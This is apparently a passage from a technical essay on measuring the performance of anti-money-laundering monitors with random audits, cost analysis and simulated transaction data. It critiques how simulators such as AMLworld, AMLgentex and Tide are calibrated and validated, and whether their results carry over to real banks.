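Card fraud is easier to measure than money laundering because customers complain about purchases they did not make. One specialist told Redhead that laundering produces no such reports.

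### Auditing cases at random

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that a bank's records can't establish the current error rate of automatic decisions without some assumption about the cases whose labels are still missing. The proof describes two worlds with identical records so far. In one, every payment the system has just approved is honest, and in the other, every one is fraudulent. No calculation from the records can distinguish the two worlds, so no guarantee based on the records alone can hold in both.

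Deng's remedy is to audit randomly chosen cases, including ones the monitor would have let through, so that the audited cases are representative of the rest. The bank then calculates an upper limit for the error rate in the audited cases and adds an allowance for how much that rate may have changed since. The allowance grows as the audits age. The bank has to guess the rate of change in advance, and if the guess is too low, the guarantee fails.

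Deng tried this on public datasets with simulated audits. On one day in a set of online payments, the system had 6,643 audited low-scoring payments to draw on, of which 85 were fraudulent. With no allowance for change, this put the upper limit on the fraud rate at 1.9%, just below the permitted 2%, so the system could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments automatically. Staff reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. Of the 2,777 approved automatically, 41 (1.5%) were fraudulent.

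Audits take staff time, so more of them are not always better. In the same dataset, with results arriving after three days, staff had to review 27% of payments when they audited 5%, 23% when they audited 10%, and 38% when they audited 30%. The bank lacked the evidence to approve payments automatically when staff audited too few, and the audits themselves became most of the work when they audited too many.

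Random audits are much less practical for laundering. On AMLworld's low-crime data, a monitor with 90% recall that flags 1% of innocent transactions misses about one offence for every 17,000 transactions it doesn't flag. A bank would have to audit about 17,000 unflagged transactions to expect to find one missed offence, and the auditor would have to recognise it. Random auditing removes the bias in which cases get labelled, but auditors can still label them incorrectly.

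### What it means to miss nothing

In a simulation, a monitor sometimes catches every offender. Suppose it catches all of 300 independent attempts. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n attempts is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 300 attempts, this chance is 5% when m is about 1%. A monitor with a higher miss rate would have missed at least one attempt more than 95% of the time. The upper limit for the miss rate, with 95% confidence, is therefore

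m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n for large n. It is 9.5% after 30 perfect attempts, 1% after 300 and 0.1% after 3,000. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and 300 attempts give a limit of 1.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends this more general formula for medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect.

Medical researchers know the approximation 3/n as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. This is less of a problem in a simulator, which records every miss. If a bank finds no missed launderers among 300 customers, its staff may have failed to recognise them.

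The limit applies only if the attempts are independent. If the 300 attempts consist of 30 plans with ten near-identical attempts each, and the monitor catches either all ten attempts in a plan or none, the test effectively has only 30 attempts and the limit is 9.5%. The same could happen with many copies of one AI model. If a program repeats one fixed script 300 times against a monitor that always reacts the same way, the test amounts to a single attempt.

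It also applies only to the kind of adversary in the sample. Suppose one attempt in 200 uses a method that the monitor can never detect. A sample of 300 attempts has a 22% chance of containing none of these, in which case the monitor gets a perfect score. The limit of 1% would still be correct as an average over attempts like those in the sample. But real offenders who discovered the method could use it every time, and the monitor would miss every attempt.

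Deng calculates that a bank needs 299 audits without an error to establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%. If changes in behaviour since the test may have raised the error rate by up to half a percentage point, the bank needs 598. If they may have raised it by a full percentage point, no number of audits is enough.

A perfect score also has to be read together with the number of false alerts, since a monitor that flags everything misses nothing.

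### The cost of review

A specialist at a software vendor told Redhead that staff time typically makes up over 90% of the cost of an alert. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings* mentions a later survey by the Bank Policy Institute, in which banks needed an average of 21.41 hours to complete a suspicious activity report, ten times the official estimate. The institute represents banks, so it has an interest in showing that the rules are expensive, but the figure is at least possible. At that rate, the 640,000 reports from 2017 would have taken nearly 7,000 full-time staff, and the banks in that survey employed over 14,000 people in this area of compliance.

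A useful measure should therefore account for how many alerts the staff can handle. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) converts alerts per 10,000 transactions into analysts' hours. It concludes that a conventional rule-based monitor would produce at least ten times as many alerts as investigators could manage, although the calculation uses hypothetical transaction volumes. *KONTOGRAPH* instead fixes the number of alerts at 200 per day, about 3.5% of payments, and reports how many confirmed offences are among them. Real banks have less freedom to set such a limit. Redhead notes that US authorities have fined banks for capping alerts at a number their staff could handle.

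*KONTOGRAPH* also estimates costs, counting €35 for each investigation and €12 for inconvenience to a customer. It assumes that an alert prevents 85% of a loss. The table compares four monitors. The ranking score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is similar to average precision.

| Monitor | Ranking score | Confirmed offences caught, of 44 | Cost per 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
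| LightGBM | 0.005 | 40 | €20,459 |
| LightGBM with network features | 0.014 | 35 | €53,529 |
| Temporal graph network without memory | 0.073 | 34 | €21,627 |
| Temporal graph network with memory | 0.172 | 40 | €19,997 |

The graph network with memory, which keeps a running record of each account, has a ranking score more than 30 times LightGBM's, but it catches the same number of confirmed offences within the 200-alert limit and costs only 2% less. Adding network features to LightGBM improves its ranking score but more than doubles its cost. The paper attributes the higher cost to lower recall, but the graph network without memory catches one offence fewer than LightGBM with network features, at less than half the cost. The size of the missed payments must therefore matter too. With only 44 confirmed offences, a few large payments can determine which model costs less.

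The cost formula can be wrong. An early version of *KONTOGRAPH*'s formula treated each detected crime as income for the bank. As a result, the program that set the threshold selected one that caught 2.7% of the offences over one that caught 97%. *KONTOGRAPH* corrected the formula, because detecting a crime prevents a loss but earns the bank nothing.

Deng found that counting offences can also misrepresent how much money is at stake. In a set of card payments, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments. But in a set of Bitcoin transactions, fraud's share of the money was less than a twentieth of its share of the transactions.

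### The delay before detection

Recall is the same whether a monitor catches a launderer after a day or after a year. The delay matters more for laundering than for card fraud because, as Jensen and Iosifidis point out, laundering has no direct victim to report it and can go undetected for longer. A simulator records when each scheme began, so researchers can measure how much time passed and how much money moved before the first alert. In AMLworld's sample ledger, for instance, a monitor that flags only complete cycles would not catch A's nine-week scheme until the money was back with A.

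*Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024), a literature review, found that few papers treat real-time operation or late verdicts as a challenge, because laundering investigations always happen after the fact. Instant payments have made this reasoning harder to defend. EU rules require banks to complete them within ten seconds, so a bank that waits to investigate can no longer count on recalling the money.

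Late verdicts also leave a bank with less evidence about its own monitor. In Deng's card-payment data, with 10% of payments audited, the evidence was sufficient to permit automatic decisions 25% of the time if audit results arrived at once, but only 3% if they took seven hours. Banks may wait far longer for confirmation of laundering. Östman and colleagues write that banks rarely hear of a conviction promptly, if at all, and that criminals may have changed their methods by then.

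## Calibrating and validating a simulated population

A simulator can count the offenders a monitor missed, but its programmers invented those offenders. The counts are useful only if the simulated customers and offenders resemble real ones in the ways that affect what the monitor detects. Birks and colleagues describe three checks that builders of agent-based models commonly use. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended. Calibration adjusts the parameters until the output replicates known data. Validation tests the model's accuracy in a new context.

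Suppose the customers of a simulated bank receive their salaries at the end of each month. Checking that the money arrives on the right day is verification. Adjusting their spending until they make as many January payments as real customers did is calibration. If the simulation then reproduces the real payments in July without further adjustment, that is evidence of validity.

Verification matters because the same few lines of code control every agent, so a small slip can make the output meaningless without making it look wrong. AMLgentex, for example, draws incomes from a log-normal distribution, using the mean and median for each age group in Sweden. If m is the mean and M the median, the distribution's spread should be

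σ = √(2(ln m − ln M)).

A mean salary of 30,000 kronor a month and a median of 28,000 give a σ of 0.37. A programmer who left out the inner brackets would get 3.2, which would raise the mean to about 5 million kronor. Someone who checked only the median would miss the error, because the median would be unchanged.

Builders also need to check that the output contains what the user asked for. Östman and colleagues report that AMLSim's patterns do not always match the ones specified. They also warn that their own program discards normal patterns that don't fit, then removes accounts that have no pattern, so the final network's distribution of connections may differ from the one requested.

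People use the word "validation" loosely. *Tide* (van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu, 2026) describes a generator of laundering data with a two-stage "validation process". One stage checks that the inserted patterns follow their formal definitions and the user's settings, which is verification. The other trains monitors on the data to see whether the laundering is detectable but not too easy to detect. Neither stage compares the simulated launderers with real ones. *AMLNet* calibrates its simulation by refining spending profiles, risk thresholds and transaction frequencies until the simulation matches real-world benchmarks, so the match can't also count as validation.

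### What counts as a match

There is no agreed level of error below which a simulation passes. Birks and colleagues write that modellers have to decide for themselves which features to compare and whether the results are close enough.

One option is face validation, in which experts judge whether the output fits their understanding of the real system. This takes little effort, and an expert would immediately notice an average salary of 5 million kronor. It works less well for offenders, because investigators learn what laundering looks like from the cases that reach them, which leave out undetected laundering.

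A more demanding option, which comes from ecology, is to compare a model with several patterns observed at different scales instead of one. Grimm, Revilla and colleagues (2005) proposed this in *Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* as a general strategy for designing and testing bottom-up models. Birks and co-workers tested a crime model against three regularities: crimes cluster in space, the same victims are targeted repeatedly, and the number of offences varies in a characteristic way with distance from the offender's home. They generated a new random street network for each run so that no particular layout could account for the results. The simulated crimes looked more like real ones as the agents followed more of the behaviour that criminological theories propose.

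Testing a model against several patterns is better than testing it against one, because a wrong model is unlikely to match them all by luck. If it has a 1 in 5 chance of matching any one pattern, it has a 1 in 125 chance of matching three, provided the patterns are independent. Often they are not. For example, any two of a customer's number of payments, average payment and total spending determine the third, so they count as only two patterns.

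A pattern also loses its value as a test once the builders have used it for calibration. Topping, Dalkvist and Grimm (2012), in *Post-Hoc Pattern-Oriented Testing and Tuning of an Existing Large Model*, used patterns both to test and to calibrate a complex model of field voles. Anyone who does both with a simulated bank should set some patterns aside for testing. They might calibrate the sizes and dates of payments, then check whether the network of who pays whom looks realistic.

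Agents' decisions usually involve some randomness, so every run is different. If two runs produce 2 and 18 laundering schemes, their average of 10 may match the real figure even though neither run does. Birks and colleagues therefore advise against looking only at averages.

### The dispute over validation

Criminologists disagree about whether models need validation and whether it is even possible. Birks and colleagues cite Berk (2008) as arguing for validation to prove that a model adequately reflects some real-world patterns. By that criterion, a model must be compared with real observations, and plausible rules or expert approval can't replace that comparison. Other researchers hold that validating empirical models is impossible, that it depends largely on the application, or that it is unnecessary.

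Matching a simulation to real data can be unnecessary when the aim is to explore a theory. Groff (2007), whose work Birks and colleagues review, simulated street robbery with fixed numbers of potential offenders and victims. As people spent more time away from home, they became more likely to be robbed. The experiment shows that a change in routines is enough to change the amount of crime, even if the simulated city resembles no real one, but not that such a change caused any actual rise in robbery.

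A mismatch between simulated and real data can count against a model. If simulated crimes are scattered evenly across a city, for example, something in the model is wrong, since real crimes cluster. But a match never proves that the same mechanism produced both sets of data, so the claim that validation is impossible has some force.

For testing monitors, the most helpful view is that validation depends on the use. Measuring how fast a monitor runs requires a realistic volume of payments. Estimating the number of false alerts requires realistic honest customers, and estimating recall requires realistic offenders. Predicting what happens after a bank introduces a new control also requires offenders who react realistically. A simulator may be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. This view is compatible with Berk's criterion, which can be applied to each use separately.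 Before relying on a recall figure, a bank should ask what evidence about real offenders could have shown the simulation to be wrong.

### Measuring statistical distance

A common method is to measure how far the simulated data are from real data. MoMTSim, a simulator from Makerere University in Uganda, models the clients, merchants and banks in a mobile-money system. Azamuke (2024), in *Synthetic Mobile Money Transaction Dataset*, used three techniques to compare its output with real transactions:

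- The sum of squared errors is Σ(rⱼ − sⱼ)², where rⱼ is a real statistic, such as the number of deposits, and sⱼ is its simulated counterpart.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses D = max |F_r(x) − F_s(x)|. F_r(x) is the share of real values no greater than x, F_s(x) is the same share for simulated values, and D is the largest gap between them.
- A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between each pair of real and simulated values against their average, which reveals whether the errors grow as the values do.

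The sum of squared errors can understate an important failure. Suppose a real service has 1,000,000 deposits and 500 frauds, and the simulation produces 1,001,000 deposits and no fraud. The 0.1% error in deposits adds 1,000,000 to the sum, while the missing frauds add only 250,000. Dividing each error by the real value before squaring it would correct this.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one variable at a time. Shuffling the recipient column in a table of payments would leave the distribution of amounts unchanged, so D would be zero, but it would scramble the chains, cycles and fan-ins in the data.

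Researchers often have only aggregates to calibrate against. *MoMTSimDP*, a version of the simulator with mathematical privacy guarantees, uses details of client profiles and the counts, totals, averages and standard deviations of transactions. Very different behaviour can produce the same aggregates. For example, twenty payments of 50 and five payments of 200 both total 1,000. *Synthetic logs generator for fraud detection in mobile transfer services* describes an early simulator whose total spending was correct but whose individual transactions were unrealistic, because its developers had overfitted the settings for the timing and size of payments.

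Fitting one statistic can also mean missing another. Van den Beukel and colleagues calibrated Tide's payments to figures from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which put the average payment at $60. They chose a median of about $45 and a wide spread to allow for occasional large payments. Before they cut off the extremes, the distribution had a mean of about $92, roughly 50% above the real average. They accepted this kind of mismatch to get realistic large payments, which is reasonable if large payments matter more for the monitor than an accurate average.

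### How well AMLworld fits

Altman and colleagues compare AMLworld with real data in several ways, including how often certain laundering patterns occur. In their largest low-crime dataset, 8,212 of 176 million transactions belong to gather-scatter or scatter-gather patterns, about 1 in 21,440. They calculate a rate of about 1 in 21,000 for the Italian bank they cite.

That is very close, but the Italian figure is an estimate. The study of the bank reported 855 schemes, each with fewer than 20 accounts. The rate of 1 in 21,000 assumes that each scheme accounted for about ten of the bank's 180 million transactions. An average of five would give 1 in 42,000, and an average of 20 would give 1 in 10,500. AMLworld's own schemes of these two types average 14.7 transactions. If the Italian schemes did too, the bank's rate would be about 1 in 14,400.

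The rates would still be of the same order of magnitude, which is some evidence that AMLworld isn't wildly wrong about how common these patterns are. However, the match covers only two of its eight typologies in one of its six datasets, and fewer than a tenth of that dataset's laundering transactions. It also compares every instance of the patterns in the simulation with only those that researchers found at the bank. Östman and colleagues point out that AMLworld needs extensive tuning and that nobody has explained how its developers tuned the published datasets. If the developers used the Italian rate as a target, the match is a result of calibration and doesn't validate the simulation.

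The ordinary payments match Federal Reserve statistics less closely than Altman and colleagues suggest when they say the mix of payment formats roughly corresponds. Cheques make up 69.7 million of the transactions in this dataset, or 44% of those not made in cash. Van den Beukel and colleagues, citing a 2022 Federal Reserve study, report that cards and direct debits account for about 91% of non-cash payments in the United States, which leaves at most 9% for cheques. Altman and colleagues relied on an older study, and their categories are not quite the same, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. A monitor trained on AMLworld could therefore learn to treat cheques as far more normal than they are.

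### Small changes with large effects

Altman and colleagues do not explain the instability they report in AMLworld, where minor changes to the parameters can greatly alter results such as the laundering rate. One reason could be that the laundering label follows illicit money, so each laundering payment can lead to others. If each leads to R more on average, one initial payment produces a total of

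1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

laundering payments, as long as R is below 1. The total is 10 when R is 0.90 and 20 when R is 0.95. Raising R by less than 6%, perhaps by making criminals spend slightly sooner, would double the amount of laundering.

A simulated population is hard to calibrate because a slightly wrong setting can ruin the fit. The number of possible combinations also grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five candidate values each give nearly 9.8 million combinations, and the builders have to run each one several times because the results vary by chance. In a thesis on MoMTSim, Azamuke (2025) describes calibration as fragile when there are many parameters and says a model can need thousands of runs to converge.

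A sensitivity analysis can show how serious the problem is. The researcher changes one parameter slightly, reruns the simulation and sees how much the results change. Checking whether the conclusion changes is as important as checking whether the laundering rate does, because a simulation might get the rate wrong and still rank two monitors correctly.

Tide's two published datasets suggest that rankings of monitors can be fragile too. Laundering makes up 0.10% of transactions in the first and 0.19% in the second. LightGBM has the best ranking score on the first, at 0.78, while XGBoost has the best on the second, at 0.85. Van den Beukel and colleagues see this reversal as evidence that their datasets can distinguish between monitors. It also means a bank using Tide to choose a monitor would have to know whether its own laundering rate was closer to 0.10% or 0.19%, which no bank knows. The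 reversal may also be partly due to chance, since the two methods are similar.

### Tuning the crime to a monitor's score

Builders can usually calibrate ordinary payments with public statistics, but there are hardly any statistics on how launderers behave. Östman and colleagues offer two ways to set the parameters in AMLgentex. A bank with real data can adjust the simulation until its network resembles the real one in features such as the number of connections and the average payment. People without such data can use a method that starts from the performance of existing monitors.

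They used the latter for their published dataset, fixing honest behaviour with the Swish statistics and searching for laundering parameters that would make a simple monitor about as inaccurate as banks report theirs to be. If φ is a set of parameters, D_φ the resulting data, and FPR the share of a decision tree's alerts that are false, the search tries to minimise

f₁(φ) = |FPR(D_φ) − 0.98|.

It also tries to minimise f₂, which measures how unevenly the decision tree relies on different columns. It keeps each set of parameters unless another set is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one.

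Suppose the search has tried three sets. Set A has an f₁ of 0 and an f₂ of 1.2, set B has 0.02 and 0.4, and set C has 0.03 and 0.6. B dominates C, so the search discards C. It keeps A and B because A is better on f₁ and B is better on f₂. Östman and colleagues would then choose A, which is closest to the target for false alerts, even though with B the decision tree relies far less on any one column.

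The search produced simulated launderers who spend an average of 328 kronor at a time outside the network, compared with 500 for honest customers. It also set the parameter for taking part in several schemes to 0.218. These values describe launderers who are hard for a decision tree to detect, and real launderers may behave differently.

The project's current documentation lists more targets that users can choose from, such as a precision of 80% among the top 100 alerts. The search can now also influence who the launderers are, by adjusting how strongly the program favours accounts with many connections or accounts in the same city. The user still chooses how well the monitor should perform, and the program searches for simulated launderers that produce that result.

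If a simulation's builders search for crime parameters that make a monitor perform badly, it is circular to treat the bad performance as a discovery about laundering. The performance doesn't validate the simulation either, because any parameters the search accepted would have produced the same figure.

The circularity can also affect comparisons between monitors. The decision tree classifies accounts by summary figures, such as average payments and numbers of counterparties, and does not use the connections between accounts. Tuning launderers to escape it tends to produce launderers whose summary figures look normal. This gives an advantage to graph neural networks, which can also use the connections. Two of these, GCN and GraphSAGE, did best in AMLgentex's experiments. They may also do best on real laundering, but the tuning probably contributed to their lead in the experiments.

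Meeting the target of 98% false alerts also doesn't reproduce the difficulty of the banks' task unless the simulation matches their base rate of money laundering. In the published dataset, 1.85% of accounts launder money, so a monitor that flagged accounts at random would have 98.15% false alerts. A decision tree that met the target would barely be better than chance. At a bank where 0.1% of accounts laundered money, a monitor with the same share of false alerts would be 20 times better than chance.

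Tide's developers used a similar loop. They trained several monitors on provisional data and checked the ranking score, which runs from 0 to 1. If the score was above 0.90, they could camouflage the laundering better or vary its timing more. If it was close to what guessing would give, they could make the laundering easier to find. The best final scores, 0.78 and 0.85, fall within the range this procedure was meant to produce.

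Tide's developers also adjusted honest behaviour to make the crime harder to detect. The simulated launderers make cash deposits of between $7,000 and $9,999 to stay below a reporting threshold, so the developers put 3–5% of legitimate background transactions in the same range. The distribution they had calibrated for ordinary payments would put only about one in 100,000 there. Other kinds of transaction are larger, so the overall share might naturally be higher, but the developers chose 3–5% to hide the launderers rather than deriving it from data. The adjustment removes a likely simulator artefact but may make the honest population less realistic.

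Townsley and Birks (2008), in *Building Better Crime Simulations*, recommend that researchers consider whether the modeller built in a result before accepting it. Researchers should then test whether the result holds for other kinds of agents, interventions, outcomes and settings, making the model more complex one step at a time. For AMLgentex, someone could tune the laundering against a graph network instead of a decision tree and see whether GCN and GraphSAGE still performed best. Townsley and Birks noted that researchers rarely replicate simulations. Outsiders can replicate AMLgentex and Tide because the generators are public, but they can't replicate AMLworld.

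### Equifinality

Even if a simulation avoids this circularity and matches good data on how much crime there is, it may still model offenders wrongly, because different mechanisms can produce the same observed pattern (equifinality).

In one population of 1,000 people, each person has a 1% chance of offending in each round. In another population of 1,000, ten people always offend and the rest never do. Both produce about ten offences per round, so a researcher who knows only the number of offences can't tell which population is the better model. If a control catches and removes everyone who offends in the first round, the first population still has about 990 people, who commit about 9.9 offences in the next round, while the second has no offenders left.

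The same data therefore fit both a model in which the control prevents 1% of offences and one in which it prevents all of them. The table adds two more populations that also fit.

| Population | Offences in round 1 | Offences in round 2, after removals |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who offend 1% of the time | 10 | 9.9 |
| 5 who always offend and 995 who offend 0.5% of the time | 10 | 5 |
| 10 who always offend and 990 who never do | 10 | 0 |
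| 10 who always offend, in a gang that replaces anyone it loses | 10 | 10 |

If the researcher had records from several rounds before the control, they could narrow the choice by checking a second pattern, the share of one round's offenders who offend again in the next. That share would be 1% if everyone offends 1% of the time, and 100% if the same ten people commit every offense. Comparing a model with several patterns helps in this way, although a launderer who opens a new account for each scheme would look like a new offender in a bank's records.

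Researchers can't use repeat offending to tell a gang from ten people acting alone, because both look the same until the control removes someone. To tell them apart, researchers need to know what happened after real offenders were removed, or need separate evidence about recruitment.

According to Birks and colleagues, criminologists commonly test interventions by building a baseline model, comparing it with real data, and then changing something to see what happens. The weakness is that the comparison supports the baseline but not necessarily the model's response to the change. Calderoni and colleagues (2021) simulated recruitment into organised crime in Sicily, and their baseline produced realistic numbers of crimes and gang members. They then compared four policies and found that all four reduced the number of active members, but only some reduced recruitment. The realistic baseline is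 not enough to support that ranking of the policies, though it helps that they based the agents' behaviour on established theories and used data from Sicily.

Duxbury and Haynie (2019) simulated attacks on criminal networks and found that the networks did not recover quickly. In the table's terms, they were slow to replace the people they lost. Evidence that real networks are equally slow would help validate the model, but Birks and colleagues say that researchers simulate organised crime because data on its people and processes are unavailable.

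### Offenders known only from those who were caught

A good fit to the population as a whole says little about the offenders because there are so few of them. Let ε be the share of payments that are laundering, H(x) the share of honest payments no greater than x, and C(x) the same share for laundering payments. For all payments together, the share is

F(x) = (1 − ε)H(x) + εC(x).

Laundering makes up only 0.28% of payments in AMLgentex's data, so replacing all the launderers' amounts with completely different ones could shift the cumulative distribution of amounts by at most 0.0028 at any point. With 10,000 real and 10,000 simulated payments, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test normally reports a difference only if the largest gap between the two distributions exceeds about 0.019. The simulated launderers could therefore be wrong in every respect and the test would be very unlikely to detect it. Lowering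 the threshold to 0.0028 would take about 470,000 payments on each side, and with that much data the test would also detect trivial errors in the simulated honest behaviour.

The builders could compare the simulated offenders separately, but only with offenders who have been caught. In *KONTOGRAPH*, for example, each typology has a standard version and an evasive one, and the simulated bank knows only of crimes that its rules flagged and an investigator confirmed. Suppose the two versions are equally common, but such a bank confirms payments from evasive schemes half as often as payments from standard ones. A builder who calibrated a new simulator to the bank's records would then make standard schemes twice as common as evasive ones, and tests on that simulator would overstate how well a monitor performs.

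In general, if a type of offence makes up a share πᵢ of all offences and the bank catches a share dᵢ of that type, its share of the known cases is

πᵢdᵢ / Σπⱼdⱼ.

The bank doesn't know dᵢ, the existing monitor's recall for each type, so the builder can't recover the true shares by dividing the number of known cases of each type by dᵢ. And if the bank never catches a certain type, there are no cases to divide.

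Researchers learn much of what they know about offenders from this filtered record. *Financial Fraud Detection Using Rich Mobile Money Transaction Datasets* (Azamuke, Katarahweire and Bainomugisha, 2025) simulates known fraud scenarios in sub-Saharan Africa. Tide's typologies come from regulators' reports and academic papers. Its developers made people aged 18–24 and over 65 more likely to act as intermediaries, and chose occupations partly by extrapolating from published cases. AMLgentex's rule for reusing accounts draws on statistics from Spar Nord, whose data covers clients who had already triggered an alert.

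Case records are still worth using because they describe methods that criminals have actually used, but they are less reliable as evidence of how common each method is. A builder can therefore keep the calibrated honest population fixed and test each monitor against many offender populations, including some in which methods that are rare in the records are common. If one monitor does better than the others against every offender population, the bank can choose it without knowing which population is most realistic. If the ranking changes with the offender population, fitting the simulation more closely to honest customers will not show which monitor is better.

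## Evidence that simulation results hold in real use

Carry-over is the extent to which a simulation result holds in real use. What has to carry over depends on how a bank uses the simulation. If it is choosing between two monitors, only their ranking has to hold. If it is deciding how many investigators to hire, or whether a monitor is good enough to rely on, the scores have to hold too. If it wants to know what a new control will achieve over several years, the simulation also has to correctly predict how offenders will respond.

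A made-up example shows how these can come apart.

| Share of launderers caught | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| In the simulation | 80% | 60% |
| In the bank, first month | 40% | 30% |
| In the bank, after launderers have adapted to the monitor in use | 10% | 25% |

In the first month, the simulation correctly ranks A above B, but both of its scores are twice as high as they should be. A bank that chose A would have the better option but get half the results the simulation predicted. Later, B would have been the better choice, which the bank could not have predicted from the first two rows.

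Retesting a monitor after changing a simulator's settings gives the weakest evidence that its results will hold in real use, because the same code generates the data both times. Testing it on a second simulator is better, and testing it on a bank's past records is better still, but only a live test lets real offenders respond to the monitor.

### Another setting of the same simulator

AMLworld has high-crime and low-crime versions, each in three sizes. Altman and colleagues trained monitors on the high-crime data and tested them on the low-crime data. The table shows F1 scores for a graph neural network called PNA and for two tree-based monitors with added information about the payment network.

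| Size | Trained on | Tested on | PNA | LightGBM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | High crime | High crime | 0.568 | 0.629 | 0.632 |
| Small | High crime | Low crime | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small | Low crime | Low crime | 0.165 | 0.208 | 0.273 |
| Medium | High crime | High crime | 0.597 | 0.595 | 0.657 |
| Medium | High crime | Low crime | 0.366 | 0.325 | 0.303 |
| Medium | Low crime | Low crime | 0.277 | 0.209 | 0.282 |

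On the small dataset, the monitors trained on high-crime data were useless. On the medium dataset, they beat the monitors trained on the low-crime data itself, probably because they had seen more examples of laundering. Results on the large dataset were mixed. The LightGBM monitor trained on high-crime data beat the one trained on low-crime data (0.218 against 0.171), while the XGBoost monitor trained on high-crime data did worse than its low-crime counterpart (0.175 against 0.242) and varied a lot between runs. Testing only one dataset size could therefore have suggested either that training on high-crime data works or that it doesn't.

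A monitor with an F1 of zero may still have learned something useful. F1 depends on the threshold for raising an alert, so a monitor can rank launderers fairly well and still score zero if none of them reaches the threshold. When Altman and colleagues gave the small-data PNA five more rounds of training on low-crime data, its F1 rose to 0.274, well above the 0.165 it reached with low-crime data alone. This suggests that its earlier training on high-crime data had helped.

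The ranking of the monitors depends on whether they are retrained. Altman and colleagues also tested two simpler graph networks, for a total of five methods. On the medium data, the five rank in the same order whether they are trained and tested on high crime or on low crime, though the top two are nearly tied on low crime. On the small data, only two adjacent methods switch ranks. But when monitors trained on the medium high-crime data are tested on low-crime data without retraining, XGBoost drops from first of three to last. A bank that trains its own monitor can therefore rely more on these rankings than a bank that buys one already trained.

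*Project Hertha* changed the offenders instead of the amount of crime. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, worked with the Bank of England to study whether a payment system's operator could help banks find launderers. The team used generative models and anonymised bank data to simulate a year of British retail payments, with 308 million transactions and 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks. They then added 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types with an agent-based model.

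The team trained the monitors on the first nine months, with labels for only seven of the typologies, and tested them on the last three. Each monitor flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The banks' monitor found 52% of the accounts involved in the seven known typologies and 33% of those involved in the three new ones. Its average precision fell much further, from 0.52 to 0.12, but that measure depends on the base rate, which is probably lower when only three typologies count as offences.

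Some of what the monitors learned from the known typologies helped them detect the new ones. Using only the payment system's data, a monitor trained on the seven known typologies found 31% of the accounts in the new ones, while a monitor that looked for unusual accounts without using labels found 5%. Flagging accounts at random would have found about 1%.

The fall from 52% to 33% is still hard to interpret, because typologies differ greatly in difficulty. Average precision was close to zero for some of the ten and around 90% for others, so the three new ones may have been harder. The team could have separated the effect of novelty from that of difficulty by repeating the experiment with different typologies held back each time. The new typologies also came from the same designers and code as the old ones, and real launderers' methods may differ more.

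The ranking of the models also changed. For the banks, XGBoost had higher average precision than a deep-learning model on the known typologies (0.52 against 0.49) but lower on the new typologies (0.13 against 0.19). A bank that chose its monitor by testing on known typologies would have picked the model that was worse on new ones.

### Another simulator

Detector rankings can change a lot between simulators, even when the detectors are retrained for each one. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, XGBoost ranked first of seven detectors on AMLSim but sixth or last on the other three datasets, where a graph network ranked first.

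*AMLNet* presents its results on a second dataset as evidence that its detector generalises. The detector has an F1 of 0.90 on the paper's own simulated data (precision 0.84, recall 0.97) and 0.69 on SynthAML, the imitation of alerts at the Danish bank Spar Nord. But the researchers trained the detector from scratch on SynthAML, so only its design carried over. Not all of the design can have carried over either, because part of it measures an account's position in the payment network, and SynthAML does not record who paid whom.

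The SynthAML score may also be too high. The researchers sampled 100,000 of the 16 million transactions and held back a fifth for testing. SynthAML labels whole alerts of about 800 transactions each. If the researchers split the sample without regard to alerts, the detector could have been trained on some transactions from an alert and tested on others from the same alert. That might help explain why its AUC of 0.80 is so much higher than the 0.64 that Jensen and colleagues' best model achieved when they split the alerts by year.

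The scores on *AMLNet*'s own data are also inconsistent. A monitor that catches 97% of laundering while flagging 0.18% of transactions must have an AUC of about 0.97 or more, but *AMLNet* reports 0.88. The figures must come from different tests or different parts of the detector. *AMLNet* describes evaluation on real bank data as an open challenge.

Two BIS projects allow an informal comparison between simulators, because both investigated whether it helps to look at payments across many banks. The earlier, *Project Aurora*, simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. It included two kinds of laundering: passing money through layers of accounts that first widen and then narrow, and splitting cash into deposits below the reporting threshold. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days.

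Rules applied by each institution separately found at most 25% of the launderers. A graph network given payment data from all six countries found about 80%. Much of that improvement came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which found more than twice as many launderers as the rules did even when each institution worked alone. The simulation also suited the graph network because the simulated launderers formed large, distinctive networks, no data were missing, and the researchers assumed that laundering patterns would stay the same over time.

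Hertha gave a much smaller benefit. Banks working alone found 44% of illicit accounts, and adding the payment system's risk scores raised this to 49%, which the project's summary reports as a 12% improvement. Both sides of this comparison used the same type of monitor, and the banks could also use what they knew about their own customers. The payment system alone found only 39%.

AMLworld, Aurora and Hertha therefore all show that combining information from several banks helps, but the size of the benefit differs. Their agreement is some evidence of a real benefit because different teams built the three simulators. But all three simulators included schemes that run across several banks, so some benefit was almost certain. In Hertha, payment-system data helped most with schemes that had many accounts in the same payment network, and much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed cash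 with other payments.

BIS Innovation Hub compares Hertha's scores with reports that up to 95% of banks' alerts can be false, and calls its results successful by that standard. About 1% of the simulated accounts were illicit and each monitor flagged 1% of accounts, so precision roughly equalled recall, and about 56% of the simulated banks' flags were false. However, these banks had complete labels for the typologies they trained on. The project's report says similar results in reality would depend on high-quality training data, among other conditions. It also says the team modelled the crime from expert input because the source data contained none.

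### Real data added to a simulation

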